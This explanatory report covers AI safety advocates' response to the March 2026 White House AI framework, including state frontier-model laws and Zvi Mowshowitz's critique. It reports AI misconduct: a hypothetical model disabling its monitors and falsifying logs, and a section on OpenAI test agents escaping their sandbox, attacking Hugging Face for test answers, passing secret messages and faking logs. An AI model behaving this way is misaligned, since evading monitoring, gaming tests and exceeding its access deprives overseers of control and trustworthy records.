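# AI safety advocates' response to the March 2026 White House AI framework

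## What did the White House propose in March 2026?

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page list of recommendations for a national law on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) covers subjects from child safety to copyright, and in its last part the White House asks Congress to override many state AI laws. The framework has no safety rules for the companies that build the most capable models. AI safety advocates objected to that combination. These are writers and organisations mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its makers can no longer control. Some advocates still welcomed parts of the framework, and they gave different explanations for why the White House wrote it this way.

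### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains. Congress can leave states room to regulate by setting a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a state may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not weaker ones, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group. Congress can instead set a ceiling, which bars states from imposing stricter requirements than the federal ones. Suppose Congress required AI companies to publish safety plans. California could also demand outside audits if that rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

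Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, reviewed a century of new technologies and found that when Congress preempted state law, it typically set a federal rule as well. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers who feared a tangle of state labelling laws lobbied for a single national one. Congress passed one with tough standards, which states could enforce but not change. The federal rule can also be weak. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress overrode it with a much milder national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins also point to a constitutional limit: the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates the private parties in that field.

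Most state AI laws have little to do with the advocates' main worry. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, many of them narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-made child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual imagery, and seventeen against undisclosed or deceptive AI in political advertising. A smaller group of bills concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which lawmakers usually identify by the computing power used to train them. Fu and Phillips-Robins counted three states with such bills in 2025. The sponsors worried about models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, and they mostly wanted transparency from developers and protection for whistleblowers.

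### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

The White House and its allies had tried twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress, each time by attaching it to a larger bill. The first attempt used that summer's budget bill. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, The Markup (2025) reported, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, took it up in the Senate. Cruz's version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking federal broadband funds, according to the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, but the compromise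 collapsed, as Hendrix (2025) recounted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the provision, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led an effort to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress passes that bill every year, which makes it useful for passing measures that might fail alone. Scalise conceded in early December that the defence bill was not the "best place" for the measure, and negotiators left it out before it reached a vote. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the second major defeat of the year, and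 noted that the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules.

A few days later, on 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. He also told two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for ways federal rules might override state ones. The order could not repeal any state law, and overriding state AI laws as a whole would require an act of Congress.

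The order therefore also instructed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy. The policy would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone otherwise lawful state laws on child safety and a few other subjects. The framework is that recommendation, as Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the day of its release.

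### The seven parts

Part I of the White House text, which concerns children, says Congress should give parents control over privacy settings, screen time and content. It also calls on Congress to require some form of age check on AI services that minors are likely to use, to require those services to have features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and to confirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI. Part I also warns against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability". *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology trade association, soon cited that wording in opposing a state AI bill in Tennessee.

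Part II, on communities, asks Congress to keep the cost of new data centres off household electricity bills, speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure, strengthen efforts against AI-enabled scams and help small businesses adopt AI. It also contains the framework's only reference to frontier models, in a recommendation that places no duty on the companies developing them. The recommendation asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, and that the agencies plan for any security concerns in consultation with the developers.

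Part III deals with creative work. The administration believes that training AI models on copyrighted material is lawful, but wants the courts to settle the question without interference from Congress. It suggests that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies and creating a federal protection against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Part IV covers free speech. The White House asks Congress to bar the federal government from pressing technology companies to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give citizens a way to seek redress when agencies try.

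Part V, on innovation, recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, and wider access to federal data for training models. It recommends against creating any new federal body with the power to make AI rules, and would rely instead on existing regulators in each sector and "industry-led standards". Part VI, on jobs, recommends that Congress use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing education and workforce programmes, fund more study of how AI changes the tasks people do at work, and support AI programmes at land-grant universities.

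Preemption is Part VII of the framework, but it was less prominent in the announcement that accompanied the release. That announcement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists six objectives that match the first six parts. It doesn't use the word "preemption", but it does warn of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" and says the framework can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the country. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that responded, therefore slightly overstated the omission when it said the White House had left preemption out of its press release entirely.

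### The request to override state laws

Part VII begins with a general request: Congress should "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and put a "minimally burdensome national standard" in their place. The White House does not define an undue burden. It does list three kinds of state law that Congress should keep:

- laws of general applicability that states enforce against AI developers and users under their traditional police powers, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
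- zoning laws and other state authority over where AI infrastructure goes;
- requirements for a state's own use of AI, whether in what it buys or in services such as policing and public education.

A law of general applicability, in the usual legal sense, applies to everyone and affects AI only incidentally, as a fraud statute does. Kraus points out that this makes the first exception hard to interpret, since it might not cover a child safety law that a state wrote specifically for chatbots.

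The White House also names three things that states should not do:

- regulate AI development, which it describes as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security;
- "unduly burden" Americans' use of AI for an activity that would be lawful without AI;
- penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The bar on regulating development probably means laws about how companies build models, as opposed to how people use them. Kraus thinks the bar on burdening lawful use is aimed at laws such as Colorado's AI Act. As it stood that spring, the act would have required businesses to carry out yearly impact assessments when they used AI in decisions about hiring, lending or housing. A manager who makes the same decision without AI must obey anti-discrimination law but does not have to carry out these assessments.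 It is unclear how far this principle extends. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, asked whether it might also stop a state from requiring AI systems to refuse harmful requests, since no comparable restriction exists for other technologies.

The clause on third parties would protect a developer when, for instance, a criminal uses its model to write malicious software. If a state's ordinary negligence law allowed a penalty against the developer in that case, the first exception would preserve the law, but the third-party clause would block its use. The White House does not indicate which should take precedence.

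The framework doesn't use the words "floor" or "ceiling", but its three prohibitions would work as a ceiling on state law. For AI development, that ceiling would come with almost no federal rules. CSET thinks the White House wants Congress to ban state action in these areas and then not act itself. Such a statute could run into the limit Fu and Phillips-Robins describe, that Congress must regulate private conduct in a field before it can bar states from regulating it.

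### Legal status and Republican reception

The framework has no legal force. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm alert (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026), describes the framework's contents as nonbinding recommendations, and CSET adds that, unlike the December order, the framework gives no instructions to federal agencies. State AI laws did not change on 20 March, and changing them would require Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it. The White House hoped this would happen "in the coming months". In early June, House Republicans were still preparing to release their own text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026).

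House Republican leaders endorsed the framework within hours. In a joint statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and the chairs of the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science committees called it "a roadmap" and committed to acting on it. Cruz supported it too. Blackburn, who had released her own draft AI bill two days earlier, was polite but stressed the need for something that could pass both chambers. Passing the Senate would be harder than winning over House leaders, because a bill would need Democratic votes there, as Kim and O'Brien (2026) noted in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Republicans were also less united than the joint statement suggested. A week later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found them split over whether platforms should be liable for harm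 to children, how to protect creators, and what to do about local anger at data centres.

### The main respondents among safety advocates

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, went through the text line by line in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* (2026). Transformer, a newsletter from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, focused on the framework's politics in *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, described "Big Tech" and its allies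 in the administration as "desperate to stop states from regulating AI".

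## Which safety rules for frontier models would have been lost?

When the White House released the framework, California had rules in force that gave developers of frontier models legal safety duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. New York was a week away from completing its own rules, and the federal government had no equivalent. How much safety advocates stood to lose therefore depends on which parts of the two state laws Congress would have overridden by following Part VII of the framework, and on what the White House offered instead.

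### Who the state laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

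SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Safety advocates worry most about these harms. The law does not cover discrimination in hiring, which Colorado's AI Act addresses.

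New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds and almost the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, eight days after the December order, on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The legislature finished passing the amendments on 11 March 2026, according to another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed them on 27 March, a week after the framework came out. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

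### What developers must do

Both states require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Neither state sets a minimum standard for these choices, so a company can pick its own danger thresholds, and a weak plan is lawful if it covers every topic. The state can fine a company for departing from its plan. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, Mission Local reports, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

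Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Both laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

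Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state. An incident counts if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

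Deception is the only one of these that a company might have to report before anyone has suffered harm.

The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines and enforcement:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
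| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are subject to them. A $1 million fine would be slightly less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers.

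California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed the group covered. An engineer outside that group must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

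New York imposes some duties that California does not. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file a statement identifying its owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of a new office's costs. The office can write regulations to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The White House advised Congress not to create a federal body of this kind.

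### Testing the duties against Part VII

Company safety plans are the most exposed to preemption, because the White House wants to stop states from regulating "AI development". Much of what these plans cover, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and security for unreleased weights, happens before a model has outside users. Kraus, writing in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, thinks safety plans are a more likely target than incident reports if the White House cares mainly about development. Kraus treats incident reporting as a rule about deployment, meaning the release and use of finished models.

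That distinction is useful, but it does not divide the state laws cleanly, and the White House does not define "use" or "development." Safety plans also cover the decision to release a model. Incident reports can concern a model that has never left the company, and developers must indicate in each report whether the incident involved internal use. A court that read "development" broadly might block reports about unreleased models and allow reports about released ones. The periodic summaries of internal risk are even harder to classify, because a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor is both using AI and developing it.

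The clause on third parties would probably leave most of both laws intact, since California and New York penalise developers for their own failures and not for other people's crimes. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen that killed a hundred people, SB 53 would not make the developer liable for the deaths. The developer would have to report the incident, and the attorney general could seek a fine if it failed to do so. A company might argue that such a fine stems from someone else's crime, but the fine would be for the company's own failure to report.

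The bar on unduly burdening lawful uses of AI also fits poorly, since neither state places duties on people or businesses that merely use a model. A developer could try using it to challenge the internal risk summaries, arguing that its engineers may lawfully write software without AI and need no risk summary when they do, but that argument would be a stretch.

The general request that Congress preempt laws with "undue burdens" is a greater threat to the state laws. Their burden looks modest. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and it let companies use a document they already produce to meet the requirement to publish a report with each new model. It also barred California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's filings and fees add to the burden,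 but Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California compliance work there. The White House's complaint about "fifty discordant" standards would be stronger if many other states passed frontier laws with different definitions.

Part VII also contains the broader principle that states should not govern "areas better suited to the Federal Government" or act against the national strategy for AI dominance. Congress could use this principle to displace state requirements for incident reports as well as safety plans, by arguing that biological weapons and major cyberattacks are matters of national security. Both states can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, but, as Davis Polk noted, no such rule existed.

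The exception for laws of general applicability would not obviously save either statute, because both apply only to companies that train models above a computing threshold. States could still use ordinary laws against deception if a company lied about its safety practices. California's general whistleblower law would also survive, but it would be a weaker substitute. According to the legislature's summary, that law protects employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 also protects those who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. If Congress removed the state's safety duties, there would also be fewer violations to report.

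A federal bill could have left some of the rules in place. SB 53 ceases to apply only "to the extent that it is preempted", and both legislatures provided that if a court struck down one section, the others would stand. If Congress had read "development" narrowly and ignored the broader principle, the safety plans would have been lost, but most incident reporting could have continued. A bill that preempted as much as Part VII allowed would have left the two states with little more than their general laws.

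### What the White House offered instead

The framework's one recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies should be able to understand them and plan for concerns, which would build the government's own expertise. According to Kraus, Kratsios later said the administration wanted these agencies to have "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate models. Kraus takes this as a sign that the aim is to hire technical staff, but adds that it remains unclear which agencies the White House had in mind and which threats it takes most seriously.

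This could help a lot with biological risks, because government specialists have access to classified knowledge about weapons and may be better placed than a company to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build one. They could also prepare for misuse, for instance by stockpiling treatments. For cyber risks, an agency that learned in advance that a new model was unusually good at finding software flaws could warn power companies and hospitals to fix theirs. In both cases the agency would need access to the model before its release, but the White House does not recommend that Congress require developers to grant it.

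Loss of control is harder to handle this way. A model might evade its developer's safeguards months before anyone outside the company knew the model existed, and an agency could not detect this from its understanding of earlier, public models. The developer could tell the agency but would have no duty to. It is also unclear whether the White House counts a model's escape from its own developer among the "national security considerations" it wants agencies to understand.

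The two state laws give officials information and company promises that the state can enforce, but not the power to block a release because a model is too dangerous. This information would be valuable to a federal agency with capable staff, and California's officials may already pass incident reports to the federal government. By displacing those reports, Congress would take a source of information away from the agencies the White House wants to strengthen.

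The advice against a new federal rulemaking body would make this gap harder to fill. The White House would rely on existing regulators, each of which oversees a particular sector. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, could examine a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, but it would have no obvious reason to examine how the developer contained that model during training. Kraus sees the advice as a second shield against regulation of AI development, since Part VII would already restrain the states. The industry standards that the White House favours could guide careful companies, but SB 53 already requires a developer to explain publicly how it takes account of such standards, and makes that explanation binding.

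Read strictly, the advice does not rule out federal safety rules. Congress could write a duty to report incidents into a statute and have an existing agency enforce it. But the White House wanted the national standard to be "consistent with these recommendations", and none of them includes such a duty.

### An incident in February 2027

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco and New York. At noon on Monday 1 February 2027, its engineers discover that an unreleased frontier model has been switching off the software that monitors it and adding false entries to the logs. Staff in both offices use the model for everyday programming, and it did this during ordinary work. Nobody has been hurt. The company's specialists conclude that the behaviour makes a catastrophic loss of control materially more likely, so it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

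Under the state laws, the company must report to New York by noon on Thursday 4 February and to California by Tuesday 16 February. If the model also posed an imminent risk to life, perhaps because it had entered a hospital's systems, the company would have until noon on Tuesday 2 February to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Each report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

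The company must also do whatever its own safety plan promises for such incidents. If the plan commits the company to suspending the model and the company keeps using it, either state's attorney general can seek a fine. The company must include any new assessment of the risk from internal use in its next summary to each state. A member of the San Francisco safety team who suspects a cover-up can report it to California's attorney general with legal protection, but the RAISE Act gives a colleague in New York no equivalent protection.

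The public might hear very little about these incidents, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, and New York's new office will do so from 2028.

If Congress had enacted the framework as written, and courts had read Part VII broadly, the company would not have to file an incident report or follow a binding safety plan. It could consult a national security agency or fix the problem quietly. General laws would still apply if, for example, the model had injured someone or exposed personal data. A narrower reading of Part VII might preserve incident reporting in general, but the duty to report this incident could still be preempted because the model is still under development.

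### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch files from outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test.

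OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. There were no known deaths or injuries. KQED also attributes the lack of a reporting duty to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the statute excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The attack was therefore arguably reportable as deception, if the agents' behaviour also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

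The episode weakens the claim that preemption would have removed a strong protection. The public learned of the attack because the two companies disclosed it, and OpenAI chose which outside investigators to admit. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Advocates have a better argument in the aftermath, when California was free to improve its law. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 9 September Newsom signed two bills, one setting criteria for independent AI verification organisations and the other creating a register of AI auditors, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association,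 objected that the bills could add to regulatory fragmentation, much as the White House had argued about state laws in general. Later that month Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). If Congress had already barred states from regulating AI development, California would have had much less room to respond.

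California also used general laws of the kind the White House said it would leave in place. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, which resembles an ordinary deception claim that the framework's first exception would probably protect. It also alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Under a statute based on the framework, OpenAI could have argued that this second allegation was an attempt to regulate AI development.

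The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

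## Why did Zvi Mowshowitz call it an improvement and still reject it?

Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter with weekly issues on AI research, business and policy. He thinks AI systems more intelligent than humans could well kill everyone, and he judges AI policy largely by that risk. In *AI 147 Flash Forward* (2025) he nonetheless described himself as a technological optimist and said it would be "deeply foolish" to stop building data centres.

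Mowshowitz published his post on 20 March 2026, the day the White House released the framework, with the subtitle "An Improvement, But My Offer Is (Still Almost) Nothing". He thought some of the proposals were good, but he could not support even a strong bill based on the text as written, because it would override state laws "in the most important places" and replace them with essentially nothing.

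### What Mowshowitz welcomed

Mowshowitz began with a change in procedure from 2025. The White House was now asking Congress to pass a law, and it accepted that it needed some policy of its own if it wanted to stop states from making theirs. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz (2025) had called that summer's attempt to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill "insane", and suspected that its backers were testing whether a later attempt could succeed. He also took the framework as an admission that the White House couldn't get a ban on state AI laws through Congress just by attaching a few child safety rules.

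On child safety, Mowshowitz gave qualified support to age assurance, which means checking whether a user is a minor. He thought the proposal sounded like a demand that everyone prove their age, but people had assured him that it meant using AI to detect likely minors. If so, and if small platforms were exempt, he found it acceptable and wanted the same for social media. The White House text leaves this unclear, since its only example is "parental attestation", in which a parent vouches for the child.

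He welcomed faster permits for AI infrastructure, though he noted that Congress could speed them up without the rest of the package. He also liked the idea that national security agencies should understand frontier models, because the Pentagon's public statements had convinced him that it had "no idea how any of this works". But he had "zero expectation" that the agencies would use this expertise on the most important risks.

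His warmest praise was for Part IV, on free speech: "Good. Great, even."

### Free speech and the dispute with Anthropic

In Part IV, the White House asks Congress to stop the federal government from coercing technology companies to "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas", and to let Americans seek redress when an agency tries to censor an AI platform or dictate the information it provides. Mowshowitz agreed with both proposals but said the executive branch was "currently doing exactly this" and could stop without a new law. He gave no example there, but elsewhere in the post he repeatedly mentioned the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

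That dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department asked Anthropic to put Claude on one of its internal platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The department wanted them to allow "all lawful uses". On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that implies a supplier might sabotage its own products. The ban was still in force when the White House released the framework three weeks later.

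Six days after Mowshowitz's post, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked these measures. In the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that the evidence supported an inference that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising its contracting position in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that the Pentagon could still move to another supplier. Lin reached a final judgment in August. In the *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), she called the broad measures against the company "illegal and baseless".

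A month later Anthropic lost in another court, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, which led to two cases, as Parloff explained in Lawfare. The appeals court read the statute before it broadly, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that government contractors may now hesitate to publicise their disputes with the department.

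Mowshowitz was worried about federal power, not military AI as such. In *AI 146 Chipping In* (2025) he had said he favoured building autonomous weapons and thought it hopeless to try to keep AI out of the military. But in *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2025) he had warned that once Congress barred the states from acting, the executive branch could enforce federal AI rules selectively and use them as leverage over companies. The treatment of Anthropic made that fear look realistic and gave him a reason to value limits on federal coercion in any bill that moved power from the states to Washington.

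Part IV would probably have helped Anthropic less than Mowshowitz's praise implies. The Pentagon wanted to change what customers could do with Claude, which isn't obviously a demand to "alter content". It could also have said that its motive was military need, not partisanship or ideology. The retaliation Lin found was for Anthropic's own statements to the press, and she could already act against that under the First Amendment.

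A statute could still make such cases easier to win. Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* cites the framework as support for a bill that would let Americans take legal action when federal employees press AI companies to filter viewpoints or spy on users because of their beliefs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the bill follows the logic of a companion measure that would let a claim proceed even if the coercion failed. That would matter to a company that resisted the pressure.

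### The objection

Mowshowitz thought the six objectives in the White House announcement mattered much less than the seventh part, on preemption, which says states should not be permitted to regulate AI development. He replied, "This Federal Framework does not regulate AI development. At all." If Congress enacted the framework, no level of government would have rules written for how a company tests, secures or contains a model while building it.

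He saw the same gap in the clause on third parties. States could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to commit a crime, and the White House proposed no federal penalty either. He concluded that developers would bear no responsibility for their users' crimes, however negligent the developers had been. That slightly overstates the point, since the exception for general state laws might still leave some liability in place.

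Mowshowitz also argued that sector regulators cannot handle existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but gave little explanation. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, provides more of the reasoning. Sector regulators and industry standards might work reasonably well for familiar uses of AI, but no sector regulator would be in charge of a general-purpose model that helped someone make a biological weapon, carried out cyberattacks on its own or escaped its developer's control. That would leave only industry standards, which companies can abandon. The centre points out that Anthropic had already overhauled its main safety policy and that OpenAI had dissolved its alignment team.

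The framework's one recommendation on frontier models does not fill this gap. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* makes a complaint similar to Mowshowitz's, that the administration seems interested in reducing the dangers of frontier AI only where they affect national security.

Mowshowitz also argued that letting states enforce only their general laws would still leave companies facing different rules in different states, the same patchwork problem the White House had complained about. Judges and agencies would be applying laws not designed for AI, and he doubted that they would understand how those laws applied to it.

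### "My offer is nothing"

The phrase in the subtitle probably comes from *The Godfather Part II*, where a senator demands a bribe from Michael Corleone, who replies that his offer is nothing. Mowshowitz puts the White House in Corleone's position because it wants the states to give up their powers and offers nothing in return.

He had been describing preemption this way for months. In November 2025, after a draft of the December order became public, he wrote in *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All At Once* that AI companies wanted preemption and were offering "nothing, or damn close to nothing" as a national standard. He challenged them to prove him wrong with an actual proposal. In December David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, previewed the order and argued that existing laws already protected what mattered. Mowshowitz responded in *AI 146 Chipping In* that the promised national rulebook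 was "a blank sheet of paper" and the administration's offer "100% nothing".

After Trump signed the order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 147 Flash Forward* that "minimally burdensome means nothing". He thought the promised recommendations would probably never amount to anything real. The same issue covered a proposal from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. He summed it up as "nothing, except also give us money", because it combined very light rules with public spending on research, training and computing resources.

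The four-page March framework proved Mowshowitz partly wrong, because the White House now had proposals and he liked some of them. That is why he wrote "an improvement" and "almost". He kept "still" because the White House's offer on frontier models had barely changed, and in one respect it offered less than Andreessen Horowitz had. The venture capital firm had suggested a national transparency standard, which Mowshowitz ridiculed for covering matters such as a model's release date, languages and terms of service, but the White House asked for no transparency from frontier developers at all.

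### What he would have accepted

Mowshowitz said he could see himself accepting a bill that made an exception for "classes of laws addressing frontier risks", if it was otherwise well written and well implemented. Such an exception would have kept California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and let states strengthen them. Congress could still have overridden many other state AI laws.

He set this condition in a sentence that has an "either" but no "or", so he may have had an alternative in mind. His earlier posts suggest what it was. In *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All At Once* he could see a case for barring state AI laws for two or three years, but not ten, if Congress also passed strong transparency rules and the government was willing to act on what it learned. In *AI 146 Chipping In* he praised the national rules that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, had drafted in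 Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, calling them a possible basis for a "win-win negotiation".

Mowshowitz did not want to protect every state AI law. He called Colorado's AI Act "rather terrible" and agreed that states should not have their own copyright rules. He wanted the White House to go further on medical advice. He feared that a state could keep people from using AI for it by requiring a licence to practise medicine "in any form", and he wanted Congress to prevent this.

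He also worried about the principle that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, because some activities are harmless only because they take effort. In *AI 143 Everything Everywhere All At Once* he had described a service that writes objections to building applications in minutes. A neighbour who objects by hand causes little trouble, but local officials have to consider every objection, and thousands of automated ones could overwhelm them.

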